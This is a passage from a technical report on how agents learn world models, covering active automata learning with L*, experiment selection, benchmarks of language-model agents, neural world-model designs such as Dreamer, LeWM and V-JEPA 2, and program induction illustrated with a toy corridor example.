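2. Extend each access word by one input, and compare its answers on all the test words with those of the existing access words. If nothing matches, the extended word has reached a new state, so add it to the access words and repeat.
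3. When everything matches, build a hypothesis with one state per access word and put it to the teacher.
4. If a counterexample comes back, find the step at which the hypothesis goes wrong. This adds one access word and one test word. Return to step 2.

The three-state counter behind the corridor's lamp is a small example. The players' actions don't affect it, so it needs only one input, $s$, meaning "one step". Let the automaton accept a word if the *next* step will flip the lamp, so it accepts $ss$, $sssss$ and so on.

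At first the learner has only the empty word. Neither the empty word nor $s$ is accepted, so they look like the same state, and the hypothesis has one state and never predicts a flip. The teacher answers with the counterexample $ss$. The hypothesis treats the situation after one step as identical to the start, yet one further step leads to acceptance in one case and not in the other. The learner therefore adds $s$ to both lists, which gives this table:

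| Steps taken so far | Accepted now? | Accepted after one more step? |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | no |
| $s$ | no | yes |
| $ss$ | yes | no |
| $sss$ | no | no |

The row for $ss$ is new, so $ss$ becomes a third access word. The row for $sss$ matches the first, so the third state leads back to the start. The second hypothesis is the true three-state cycle, and the teacher confirms it. The learner has used two equivalence queries and the answers for five words.

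For an automaton with $n$ states and $k$ inputs, the Oxford notes give a limit of $n$ equivalence queries and about $n^2(1+k) + n\log_2 m$ membership queries, where $m$ is the length of the longest counterexample. The corridor's door needs at most 31 states, 30 with the door closed and one that covers every case with it open, because nothing closes it again. With three inputs and counterexamples of up to 32 steps, the limit is about 4,000 experiments. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of the original algorithm and cites extensions to machines with other outputs and to environments that involve chance.

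The weak point is the teacher, because a real environment will not check a hypothesis for anyone. As $L^*LM$ (2024) notes, people often approximate equivalence queries by random sampling. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, worked out how much sampling this takes. To test the $i$-th hypothesis, draw

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i\ln 2\right)$$

random words and compare the predictions with what happens. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the hypothesis that finally passes is wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of words drawn in the same way. For an error of 1 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, the first hypothesis needs 369 tests.

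A learner can meet that guarantee and still miss a rare but important rule. Suppose the door opened only after one particular sequence of ten actions. There are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ such sequences, so 369 random tests would almost certainly miss the right one. Choosing the tests cleverly wouldn't help, because each failure rules out only one sequence. A teacher would reveal the sequence in a counterexample. A single recording of someone who knows it would also reveal it, so in this case watching an expert is far more useful than experimenting.

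### Choosing the action that divides the candidates

A learner with a list of possible rules can choose experiments that shorten the list quickly. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* tests this in a toy software project, in which shipping features adds technical debt and debt creates bugs. The number of new bugs is the debt divided by an unknown number $k$, rounded down. Combining the possible values of $k$ with those of a few other unknown quantities gives 108 candidate rules, one of which is true.

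At each step, the active policy computes the next state under each surviving rule for every available action, and groups the rules that agree. An action that leaves all the rules in one group would eliminate none of them, so the policy picks the action that divides them most. It carries out that action and discards every rule whose prediction was wrong. If each action halved the list, seven actions would be enough to reduce 128 rules to one, because $2^7 = 128$.

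How well an action distinguishes between the possible rules depends on the state. Suppose $k$ could still be 2, 3, 4 or 5. With a debt of 1, all four values give no new bugs. With a debt of 3, they give 1, 1, 0 and 0. With a debt of 12, they give 6, 4, 3 and 2, so one observation identifies $k$. A learner may therefore have to take several uninformative steps to build up debt, which random play rarely does.

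Over the five hidden rules, the active policy needed 11.2 transitions on average and the random policy 14.7. The averages understate the difference because random play never resolved two of the rules, both with a large $k$. A reference policy that knew the true rule and eliminated as many rival rules as possible at each step needed 11.6. It did slightly worse than the active policy because it never built up debt to set up a later test.

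However, the active policy had two advantages. Its designers knew that debt exposes $k$, so they made it break ties in favour of shipping, and the true rule was always on its list of candidates. In most real problems nobody can write down such a list, and an experiment that efficiently separates candidates that are all wrong may leave the learner confident and mistaken.

The same paper tests whether a better model could make up for uninformative data. A 7-billion-parameter language model wrote programs from up to 1,000 random transitions, and these programs predicted 43 per cent of test cases correctly, compared with 100 per cent when the model received the rules in words. A 30-billion-parameter model reached 33 per cent and a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model 43 per cent. The paper attributes the errors entirely to the data, which seems too strong, because even the program that fitted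 best reproduced only about 90 per cent of the transitions it had been given, and a more capable model might have fitted the rest. But weak models can't explain why random play left two rules unresolved, because that experiment simply eliminated candidates by checking them.

### How well language models choose experiments

Menaged, Lior and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?*, tested six language models on Angluin's problem, using 80 hidden automata with two inputs and two to nine states, 20 in each of four size groups. The models could ask membership and equivalence queries, up to twice the number needed by the better of two classical algorithms, $L^*$ and a more efficient successor, TTT.

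Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the six models, solved 85 per cent of the automata with four or five states. The three models that did no extended reasoning solved none with four or more states. With eight or nine states, no model solved more than 25 per cent, while both classical algorithms, $L^*$ and TTT, solved all of them. When Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded at that size, it used about 46 per cent more queries than TTT. It could use fewer queries on easy cases. For an automaton that accepts any word containing a "b", it guessed the answer on its third query, while $L^*$ needed six and TTT needed nine.

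To diagnose the failures, Menaged and colleagues fed the words that each failed model had collected to three classical algorithms for passive learning. If any of them recovered the automaton, the model had gathered enough evidence and reasoned badly from it; otherwise, they blamed its choice of queries. All six models failed in both ways, but the weaker ones failed mostly by choosing poor queries. After about 60 steps, even the most consistent model wasted roughly a fifth of its queries, for instance by repeating a word or proposing an automaton that earlier answers had already ruled out.

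These scores are weak evidence of how an agent with better tools would perform. The models could see their earlier queries and the answers but not their earlier reasoning, and they had no tools besides the two kinds of query. An agent that can run code could run the $L^*$ algorithm.

*AutumnBench* is closer to facing an unfamiliar game. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, built it from 43 small grid worlds, 17 of which involve chance. Under their protocol, WorldTest, an agent first explores a world with no goal or reward, resetting it as often as it likes. It then faces a task in an altered version of that world or under new conditions. Each world has three tasks, for 129 in all: choosing the right contents for a hidden part of a frame, noticing when a rule changes, and reaching a target arrangement without resets.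 Even if the agent knows which kind of task is coming, it doesn't know which facts it will need.

The study compared 517 people with five models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, o3, and Qwen3-235B. The human score was higher in every world and on every type of task. PPC Land's *MIT researchers expose major gaps in AI world understanding* reports a human score of 0.935 out of 1 in an earlier version of the study. The human score represents people who did well rather than the average participant, because about 20 people attempted each problem and the study used their 80th-percentile score, whereas each model had one attempt. On tasks marked right or wrong, five successes in 20 were enough for a full human score.

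Warrier and colleagues attribute the gap to exploration and to how the models revise their beliefs. Resets and deliberate waiting each made up about 12.5 per cent of people's distinct actions, but together less than 7 per cent of any model's. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. People tended to repeat much the same actions after a reset, as one would to check whether a change made a difference. The models sometimes kept using a rule they had inferred even after identifying a new observation that contradicted it. Spending more on a model helped in 25 of the 43 worlds.

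The paper acknowledges that the link between resets and success is only a correlation. No one was tested on learning the same worlds from video alone, so *AutumnBench* measures how well an agent uses its freedom to act, but not how much that freedom helps. Newer models may well do much better. On ARC-AGI-3, another test with unfamiliar interactive environments, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores below 1 per cent for both models, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2 per cent for that model in July.

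### What passive training can teach

An agent can learn how to experiment by watching an expert do it. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained an agent purely to imitate an expert. Each episode had five variables, A to E, with new causal links between them. The expert set each variable in turn to see what changed, then used what it had found to make a chosen variable as large as possible.

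In the training data, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the test episodes, E depended most strongly on a path through D. The agent ran its own experiments, discovered the link and came close to the best possible reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to choices based on simple rules of thumb or correlations. In a version with ten variables, the agent also learned to test only the five marked as relevant, even when that combination had never appeared in training.

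This result doesn't conflict with the proofs that recordings can leave an action's effect undetermined. The agent learned an experimental procedure from recordings, then learned the new environment's rules from its own experiments. Follow-up tests confirmed that observing the new environment without experimenting was not enough. The recordings were also unusually helpful because they showed an expert experimenting systematically, with every action logged. Recordings of people who already know their environment contain much less systematic experimentation. A language model trained only to predict text could also apply such a strategy to new cases when its prompt included worked examples with explanations.

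Watching can settle an environment's own rules too, if the recordings are varied enough. Film of the corridor's lamp contains the answer to every query $L^*$ made, because the players don't affect the lamp. In the automata study, passive algorithms recovered some hidden machines from words that a language model had chosen but failed to identify the machines from itself. Old logs may be as useful as a new experiment if they have good coverage and no confounding.

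Sometimes neither watching nor experimenting is necessary. *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* considers business software whose rules each customer configures and later changes. The paper finds that when an agent can read the current rules, looking them up is more robust than training on old records.

### When to stop watching

The first step is to compare the rival sets of rules from the end of the checklist. If they agree in every situation the finished model must handle, an experiment to choose between them won't change any decision. If they disagree, the next step is to try another fitting method on the same data, which may already contain the evidence needed to choose between them, as it did in some of the failed automata runs.

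If the disagreement survives, the next step is to estimate how long more film would take to resolve it. Suppose the corridor's players push in the dark by mistake on one in every 500 visits to the door, and make ten visits an hour. The film will show such a push about once every 50 hours, while somebody in the corridor could produce one in seconds. If the list of candidates has stopped shrinking, the wait may be much longer. If an unrecorded cue is confounding the observations, waiting won't help, and somebody has to set the action independently of that cue, ideally by tossing a coin.

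The best experiment is usually the one for which the remaining candidate rules predict the most different results, after allowing for the resources and danger involved. If chance affects the result, the experiment needs repeating. For example, if the door jams on one push in ten, a single failed push in the dark is weak evidence that the lamp matters. If the lamp didn't matter and the jams were independent, three pushes in a row would all fail only one time in a thousand.

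The experiment budget should also account for resets. $L^*$ assumes that the learner can return to the start before every query, but the corridor's door stays open once it has opened, and a damaged robot stays damaged. Some experiments are also too dangerous to run on the real system, such as not braking for pedestrians to see how they react. If no safe substitute exists, the question stays open, and the planner should not depend on the answer.

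## Fitting a neural network that predicts what happens next

Once the recordings look good enough, the usual next step is to fit a neural network to them. A network is a formula with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. Training adjusts these to lower a *loss*, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. When comparing world models, it helps to look at the loss first, because training only makes a network represent things that lower it.

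If the recordings listed the whole state, a small network could take the state and action and output the next state. Video is harder. A colour frame of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, and most of them usually describe things that never change, like walls and floor. Most designs therefore begin with an *encoder*, a network that compresses each frame $o_t$ into a shorter list of numbers $z_t$, called a *latent vector* or simply a code. A second network, the predictor, estimates the next code from the present code and the action:

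$$z_t = \text{enc}(o_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \text{pred}(z_t, a_t)$$

Training both networks only to make $\hat z_{t+1}$ match $z_{t+1}$ doesn't work, because the encoder can bring the error to zero by giving every frame the same code. Researchers call this *collapse*, and the main designs differ in how they prevent it.

### Codes that can redraw the frame

The Dreamer systems add a decoder, a network that has to redraw the frame from the code. If every frame had the same code, the decoder would draw the same picture every time and the loss would be high. *Dreamer-CPC* (2026), which extends the design to teams of agents, sets out the version used in DreamerV3 (2023). Each step goes like this:

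1. The model updates a running summary of the past, $h_t$, using the previous code and action.
2. From $h_t$ alone, it predicts the odds of each possible new code. This prediction is the *prior*.
3. The encoder looks at the new frame $x_t$ as well as $h_t$ and gives its own odds, the *posterior*, from which the model draws the code $z_t$.
4. From $h_t$ and $z_t$, the model redraws the frame and predicts the reward $r_t$ and whether the episode continues, $c_t$.

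Leaving out some refinements, the loss for one step is

$$-\ln p(x_t, r_t, c_t \mid h_t, z_t) \;+\; \beta\,\text{KL}\big[\,q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\,\big]$$

The first term is large when the decoder's output is wrong. The second compares the posterior $q$ with the prior $p$ and is zero when they agree, so it measures how much the new frame changed the model's estimate. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term.

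The corridor's lamp illustrates the effect of the second term. Suppose the summary $h_t$ doesn't record the hidden step counter, so the prior gives the lamp a one in three chance of flipping. With $\beta = 1$, the term is $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ when the lamp flips and $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$ when it doesn't, or 0.64 per step on average. If the summary records the counter, the term can fall to zero. Training therefore pushes the network to track the counter, even though no frame shows it.

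After training, the model can run without any frames. Given a sequence of actions, it draws each new code from the prior (*DreamTest*, 2026). Dreamer uses these imagined trajectories to train a policy and a second network that estimates how much reward will follow from each state. The summary can take several forms. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three Dreamer designs that use a recurrent network, a Transformer (a network that can look back at any earlier step) or a structured state-space model as memory.

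A decoder also lets an engineer watch what the model predicts. But a pixel-based loss weights objects by the area they cover. If the lamp takes up 4 of a frame's 4,096 pixels, a model that ignores it still gets 99.9 per cent of the picture right, even though the door depends on the lamp.

### Codes that only have to predict

A *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, is trained by comparing the predicted code with the code of the actual next frame. The training loss has no decoder, so neither code has to contain details needed only to draw the frame. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a field of grass, where a model that predicts pixels has to model the position of every blade.

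Without a decoder, something else has to prevent collapse. One option is to use an encoder that somebody has already trained on images and keep it fixed, as DINO-WM does, but then the codes contain only what that encoder happened to learn. PLDM trains its own encoder and prevents collapse with a loss of seven terms, which engineers have to balance against each other. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, reduce this to two:

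$$\|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2 + \lambda\,\text{SIGReg}(Z)$$

The second term measures how far the codes $Z$ of a batch of frames are from a *Gaussian* distribution, a round cloud shaped like a bell curve in every direction. This is hard to check directly for codes of 192 numbers, so SIGReg projects them onto 1,024 random directions and tests whether the values along each direction follow a bell curve. Collapsed codes fail this test because they all land on the same point. The number of directions makes little difference to the results, so engineers only have to tune the weight $\lambda$.

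The model, LeWM, has 15 million parameters and trains in a few hours on one graphics processor, using frames and actions but no rewards. To plan, it encodes a picture of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted final code is close to the goal's code. The search starts with random action sequences, keeps the best ones, draws new sequences that resemble them, and repeats. On Push-T, the block-pushing task, LeWM's success rate was 18 per cent higher than PLDM's. It planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, mainly because it represents a frame with about 200 times fewer tokens (the pieces of data that a Transformer processes).

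It did worse than both on Two-Room, the simplest of the four test environments, where an agent moves between two rooms. Maes and colleagues suggest that the data varied too little to fill a Gaussian cloud with so many dimensions. The corridor would be an extreme case, because an encoder that sees one frame at a time can produce at most 20 different codes from the corridor's 20 frames.

Dropping whatever is hard to predict is also risky. The lamp looks as random as a blade of grass to a model that receives only one frame at a time. Leaving it out of the encoding therefore lowers the loss, as long as other features keep the codes spread out. LeWM's predictor takes several past frames, which would help only if they go back far enough to show the lamp's rhythm.

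TD-MPC2 (2024) also predicts codes without redrawing frames, but it trains them to predict rewards and long-run returns as well. This helps to prevent collapse, because a constant code can't predict rewards that vary. The rewards also determine what information the code keeps. If the only reward in the corridor were for reaching cell 5, a code could omit the lamp and the door and still predict rewards and returns well. Maes and colleagues therefore class both TD-MPC and Dreamer as task-specific, and present LeWM as a model for tasks that haven't been chosen yet.

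### Generating the next frame

Video models predict the next frame, or a compressed version detailed enough to turn back into a frame. Training a network to minimise squared error in the pixels alone gives blurred predictions when more than one future is possible. If the lamp is off and has a one in three chance of coming on, the prediction with the lowest expected error is a lamp at one-third brightness, which never occurs. There are two common ways to avoid this blurring.

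*Autoregressive* models divide each frame into tokens and predict them in order, each from the actions and all the tokens before it:

$$-\sum_i \ln p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{earlier tokens}, \text{actions})$$

To generate a frame, the model picks each token at random according to its predicted odds. Once it has picked "on" for one part of the lamp, it predicts matching tokens for the other parts. Generating one token at a time is slow, since 20 frames a second at 256 tokens per frame requires 5,120 predictions a second. MineWorld, an autoregressive model of the video game Minecraft, produces several tokens at once but still generates only 2 frames a second on one processor, while the game runs at 20.

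*Diffusion* models start from random noise and remove it in stages. In training, the software mixes a real frame $x$ with noise $\varepsilon$, using a random proportion $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and the network tries to recover the frame from the mixture $\tilde x$, the earlier frames and the actions $a$:

$$\tilde x = (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon + \tau x, \qquad \text{loss} = \|f(\tilde x, \tau, \text{past}, a) - x\|^2$$

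The network starts from pure noise, so its first estimate is again the blurred average. But each stage produces a slightly clearer picture, which moves the next estimate towards "on" or "off", and the final frame shows one or the other.

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) train the latest Dreamer in stages. They first train an encoder and decoder to reconstruct video frames when up to 90 per cent of the patches are hidden. They then keep these fixed and train a large Transformer to predict the encoder's codes by diffusion. Finally, they train the model to predict rewards and imitate the recorded players, then improve the resulting policy by reinforcement learning inside the model.

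Much of their work went into speed. A standard diffusion model with 64 denoising steps per frame generated 0.8 frames a second. Using only four steps raised this to 9.1 but made the video much worse. Its Fréchet video distance, which measures how much the statistics of generated video differ from those of real video, rose from 306 to 875. To recover quality, Hafner and colleagues trained the network to take large steps directly, by making one large step land where two half-sized steps would. This lowered the distance to 329. Further changes lowered it to 57 and raised the speed to 21.4 frames a second. One of these changes was to have the network predict the clean codes. It had been predicting the direction from noise to code, which caused small errors to build up from frame to frame.

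Dreamer 4 learned from 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play. People then tried 16 tasks inside the model, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14, compared with 5 in the larger version of Oasis, an earlier model. An agent trained only on the recordings and inside the model later played the real game for 1,000 hour-long episodes. It made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent of them and found a diamond in 0.7 per cent. Finding a diamond takes experienced players about 20 minutes, and no earlier agent had done it without practising in the game. An agent that used a pretrained vision-language model to imitate the recorded players made an iron pickaxe in only 11 per cent of episodes. Dreamer 4 predicts from only the last 9.6 seconds of play, so anything that happened off screen before that is lost.

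### Inferring the actions from the video

All of these models need to know what the players did. When the video has no record of it, *latent-action learning* tries to fill it in. The method known as LAPO (2024) trains two networks together. An inverse model looks at two consecutive frames, $x$ and $x'$, and outputs a code $\hat a$ for whatever happened between them. A forward model then has to predict the second frame from the first frame and the code. The loss is the forward model's error:

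$$\|x' - g(x, \hat a)\|^2, \qquad \hat a \sim q(\hat a \mid x, x')$$

The code has to be narrow. Lachapelle points out that with no limit on its size, the inverse model can simply copy the second frame into the code and the forward model can copy it out again. The error is then zero, but neither network has learned anything about actions. In the corridor, a code with 20 possible values could identify the next frame by itself. If the code has only three values, the forward model has to predict most of the next frame from the first one and use the code to determine which way the token moved.

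Even a narrow code can be meaningless if the recorded players always do the same thing in a given frame, because the forward model can then predict the next frame without the code. This is another form of the coverage problem.

In its second stage, LAPO uses the inverse model to label all the video with codes and trains a policy to predict the code from the current frame. In the third stage, it uses a small set of recordings with real actions to learn which action each code stands for. The forward model is the useful part for building a world model, and the same recordings can be used to learn the reverse mapping, from actions to codes. Genie applied the same idea on a larger scale. When a person plays in such a model, the next frame doesn't exist yet, so the inverse model can't infer the code and the player's input supplies it instead.

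Lachapelle's theorem on inferring actions in deterministic environments also explains why developers get good results with a short list of separate codes. If the inverse model's output changes smoothly as the frames change, it can't switch from code 1 to code 2 without splitting probability between codes along the way, and the theorem's version of the loss penalises such splits. An action therefore keeps the same code throughout any connected range of states. The theorem allows more codes than actions, so developers don't need to know the number of actions in advance. However, Lachapelle suspects that LAPO's inverse model may still switch abruptly because it makes a hard choice of code.

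Even a suitably narrow code may encode background changes, like the person walking past behind the robot arm. In the corridor, if the lamp takes up more of the picture than the token and the forward model sees only one frame, training can reduce the error most by using the codes for the lamp. Giving the forward model four past frames solves this because it can then predict the lamp's flips without a code. Earlier frames don't help with a shaking camera or a passer-by, though.

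Video alone doesn't reveal which on-screen changes the agent caused, so *Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* first encodes movements without separating the agent's from the rest. One network learns a vocabulary of small local movements, such as an edge shifting to the right, and a second combines the movements in a scene into one code. A decoder then learns which parts of the code correspond to real actions, using 32 trajectories with recorded actions. In tests with simulated walking and running bodies in front of distracting backgrounds, these codes translated into real actions with much less error than LAPO's, although a policy could predict LAPO's codes slightly more accurately from the current frame. An engineer who only checks how well a policy predicts the codes could therefore choose the worse method. The vocabulary also transferred between bodies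 to some extent. Training it on the walker and testing it on the runner raised the reconstruction error by 49 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for a single code covering the whole frame.

A different approach is to train the inverse model on real actions from the start. OpenAI's VPT did this for Minecraft, using recordings from paid players, and then used the model to label 270,000 hours of YouTube video. Zhu notes that the policy, the forward model and the inverse model are all parts of one joint distribution over actions and observations:

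$$\pi(a \mid h)\; p(o' \mid h, a) = p(o' \mid h)\; p(a \mid h, o')$$

The last factor is the inverse model, which depends on the policy $\pi$. For example, when the corridor's token stays in cell 5, the player either pushed or walked into the wall, and which is more likely depends on how often players do each. An inverse model trained on careful players will mislabel some of the actions of careless ones.

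### What the latest interactive video models offer

How much a person can control in an interactive video model depends on the inputs its developers chose. Genie 3 accepts camera movements and one general "interact" button, and users can also change the world by typing a description of an event. Hafner and colleagues could not test it on their Minecraft tasks because those tasks need a full keyboard and mouse.

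Genie 4 extends this. According to Google DeepMind, users can add characters, move the camera or change the weather with text while the simulation runs, and the model generates matching sound. Developers can use it through the Gemini API. In one demonstration, Gemini 4 Argon plans a robot task and passes the steps to Genie 4 as captions while the scene unfolds. This is useful for imagining how a task might go, but an engineer testing a controller needs to know what follows from a particular movement of the joints, and a caption such as "pick up the cup" already describes the result. Google DeepMind lists interactions between several independent agents as an unsolved problem, so a street with many drivers and pedestrians would be difficult to simulate.

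### A lot of video, then a few recorded actions

V-JEPA 2 gets by with few recorded actions by learning in two stages. In the first, Assran and colleagues trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters on 22 million samples, comprising over a million hours of internet video and a million still images. They hid parts of each clip, and a predictor $P$ had to fill in the codes of the hidden parts:

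$$\|P(\Delta, E(x)) - \bar E(y)\|_1$$

Here $x$ is the clip with parts missing, $y$ is the full clip and $\Delta$ marks the gaps. To prevent collapse, the target codes come from $\bar E$, a copy of the encoder whose parameters are a running average of the encoder's past parameters. Training doesn't adjust the copy directly, which makes it harder for the two networks to converge on a constant output. This works in practice, but Maes and colleagues note that the theory behind it is limited.

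The result can fill in missing video but has no input for actions. For the second stage, Assran and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and trained a new predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm under human control. They calculated each action from the arm's logged position, as the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening between frames a quarter of a second apart. The loss is the error in predicting one step ahead plus the error in predicting two steps ahead, where the model has to predict the second step from its own prediction of the first. The second term trains the model to handle errors in its own predictions, which it will have to do in a rollout.

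The team then used the model to control arms in two labs absent from the training data. Given a picture of the goal, it moved the gripper to within 4 cm of the target in three reaching tests. It could also pick up objects and put them down elsewhere, but it needed extra pictures of the intermediate steps. The team limited each movement to about 13 cm because larger ones were rare in the recordings. Such a limit is sensible for any planner whose model was trained on few examples of some actions.

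The Dreamer 4 paper measures more directly how many recorded actions a model needs. Hafner and colleagues trained the model on all 2,541 hours of video but replaced the actions in most of it with a fixed "unknown" marker. They then measured how closely its predictions matched real video, on a scale from 0 per cent for a model trained with no actions to 100 per cent for one trained with all of them.

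| Hours with recorded actions | Pixel accuracy (PSNR) | Structural similarity (SSIM) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 75% |
| 100 | 85% | 100% |

Another model received actions only for the Overworld, Minecraft's ordinary landscape. Its training video of the game's two other dimensions, which look very different, came without actions, but it still scored 76 and 80 per cent on the two measures there.

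These results suggest that a model can learn how things look and move from plain video, and then needs only a few recorded actions to learn the controls. But the coverage problem remains. Pressing "forward" does much the same thing throughout Minecraft, so a few hours of recorded play are enough to learn it. The test also used actions that human players had chosen, so it provides little evidence about unusual ones.

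### Adapting when the rules change

A model trained in one corridor would make bad predictions in another where the lamp flips every fourth step or where the left and right controls are swapped. A single frame doesn't show which corridor it is. Retraining for each one would be slow, so several research groups train a single model to infer the current rules from a few examples, the way a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt.

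*Scaling to Adapt* (Yan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds such a model on LeWM. Each training example comes from a randomly chosen environment. The model receives a *context* of up to 256 transitions from that environment, each consisting of a frame, an action and the next frame, and turns each transition into a token. It then receives a separate frame and action from the same environment and uses the relevant context tokens to predict the next code. The loss is the same as LeWM's. Because the rules differ between environments, the model can only do well by using the context. After training, its parameters stay fixed and only the context changes.

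In the main test, an agent moves around a 17 by 17 grid where hidden rules alter what the commands do, for example by rotating every movement. Yan and colleagues trained the model on single rules and tested it on pairs of rules it had never seen together. It predicted the complete next state correctly in 31.6 per cent of cases without context and in 69.3 per cent with 256 transitions as context. In a smaller test with a moving mass and unfamiliar force settings, its accuracy at picking the right next image out of 64 rose from 11.7 to 32.9 per cent.

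They also changed the context to find out what the model was using. This table gives the results for a separate set of trained models on the grid.

| Context | Correct predictions | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 7.7% |
| Right rules, same layout | 69.1% | 42.3% |
| Right rules, different layout | 69.1% | 40.8% |
| Wrong rule, same layout | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| Right rules, actions shuffled between transitions | 40.2% | 7.4% |
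| One transition repeated 256 times | 36.8% | 8.2% |

Changing the layout made almost no difference, so the model was using the effects of actions rather than recognising the scene. Context showing the wrong rule was worse than no context, so a recording made before a robot's last repair or a game's last update could be worse than no recording.

More training mostly improved the model's use of context. Between the smallest and largest amounts of computation, accuracy rose from 30.5 to 69.1 per cent with 256 transitions as context, but only from 30.5 to 34.6 per cent without context. Better predictions did not always help the agent reach its goals. On the grid, the gain in success rate from context peaked at 45.9 percentage points at an intermediate amount of training and fell to 26.6 at the largest. By then, the error in the predicted codes was still falling on the training data but had started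 to rise again for unseen pairs of rules, so the model with the lowest training loss was not the best one.

The context in these tests is more informative than an ordinary clip of the same length because it includes the actions, and a program chose them at random, which avoids confounding and most gaps in coverage. A clip of the corridor's usual players would be less informative, and a clip without actions would first need something like LAPO to infer them. The rules also have to resemble those in training. Yan and colleagues tested a rule, absent from training, that stops horizontal movement in certain rows. Context improved the model's overall accuracy but made it less accurate when the rule should have stopped the agent. In those cases, the model often predicted that the agent would go straight through.

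### Choosing a design

If the recordings include actions and the tasks are still undecided, LeWM is a reasonable starting point because it needs little compute. If they also include rewards and the task is fixed, a Dreamer model or TD-MPC2 can focus on what affects the reward. Frame generation needs much more compute, but it makes sense when people need to look at the predictions or when the policy under test takes camera images as input. None of these networks represents its rules in a form that a person can read. A decoder shows what the model predicts in a particular case, but to find out whether the model has learned that a push works in the dark, someone has to run it on that case.

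| Design | Recordings needed | What it learns | What a person can inspect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer, up to version 3 | Frames, actions, rewards | A summary of the past and a code that can redraw the frame | Redrawn frames | Fast, but suited to narrow environments |
| TD-MPC2 | Frames or measurements, actions, rewards | A code that predicts rewards and returns | Predicted rewards | Has to search for a plan at every step |
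| LeWM | Frames and actions, with varied content | A code that is easy to predict | Rough frames, after training a separate decoder | 15 million parameters; a few hours on one processor |
| Autoregressive video (MineWorld) | Frames and actions | Odds of each piece of the next frame | Full frames | 1.2 billion parameters; 2 frames a second |
| Diffusion video (Dreamer 4) | Thousands of hours of video, perhaps 100 with actions; rewards to train an agent | Detailed codes for the next frame | Full frames | 2 billion parameters; 256 to 1,024 chips to train, one to run |
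| Latent actions (LAPO, Genie) | Video, plus a few recorded actions | Codes for changes between frames, and their effects | Frames produced by each code | An extra network to train, and codes to match to actions |
| Two stages (V-JEPA 2) | Over a million hours of video, then under 62 hours of robot data | General video codes, then the effects of actions on them | Distance between a prediction and a goal picture | 1 billion parameters for video and 300 million for actions |
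| Adaptation from context | Many environments with different rules, then up to 256 transitions from the new one | How to infer the current rules from examples | Changes in the predictions when the context changes | No retraining for a new environment, but new transitions to collect |

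## Writing the rules as a program

One can look for a short program that reproduces the recording instead of fitting a network. *Program induction* means searching for a program that gives the right output for every example in a set. Here each example is a recorded transition, with an observation and an action as input and the next observation as output. An engineer can read the resulting program and run it as a simulator. There are so many possible programs that for decades researchers had to restrict the search to small, specially designed languages. Language models have loosened that restriction because they can generate plausible code in an ordinary language such as Python.

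### Propose, replay, repair

Most of these systems use some form of *counterexample-guided* search. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, describe the standard version as a dialogue. A synthesizer proposes a program that fits the examples so far, a verifier looks for a case in which it fails, and that case joins the examples. When the examples come from a recording, the procedure goes like this:

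1. Choose the objects and variables, including any that the program must remember because no frame shows them.
2. Propose a rule for how each variable changes.
3. Replay the whole record, comparing the program's prediction for each step with the next recorded observation.
4. Use the mismatches to revise the rules, then replay everything again, because a repair for one case can break another.

Suppose a learner has the corridor clip from the start of this report, with its action column, and later receives a second clip. The hidden counter starts at 0 in each clip.

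| Time | Token | Lamp | Door | Action taken next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cell 3 | off | closed | right |
| 1 | cell 4 | off | closed | right |
| 2 | cell 5 | off | closed | right |
| 3 | cell 5 | on | closed | push |
| 4 | cell 5 | on | closed | left |
| 5 | cell 4 | on | closed | push |
| 6 | cell 4 | off | open | (film ends) |

In round 1, the learner's first program moves the token correctly but never changes the lamp or the door. Replaying the original clip gives two mismatches in five steps, because the lamp came on as the token reached cell 5 and the door opened after a push. The learner adds a rule that reaching cell 5 turns the lamp on and another that a push opens the door.

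*Round 2.* The new program reproduces the original clip perfectly, although both added rules are wrong. On the second clip it makes four mistakes in six steps. A push in cell 5 leaves the door closed, so the learner limits the door rule to cell 4. The lamp is harder to explain because in both clips the player steps right from cell 4 with the lamp off and the door closed, but the lamp comes on in only one. Either chance is involved or the lamp depends on something that isn't in the frame. The learner tries a hidden counter that flips the lamp every third step.

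*Round 3.* The program now reproduces all eleven steps:

```
def step(cell, lamp, door, count, action):
    new_cell = cell
    if action == "left":
        new_cell = max(1, cell - 1)
    if action == "right":
        new_cell = min(5, cell + 1)
    new_lamp = not lamp if count == 2 else lamp
    new_door = door or (action == "push" and cell == 4)
    return new_cell, new_lamp, new_door, (count + 1) % 3
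```

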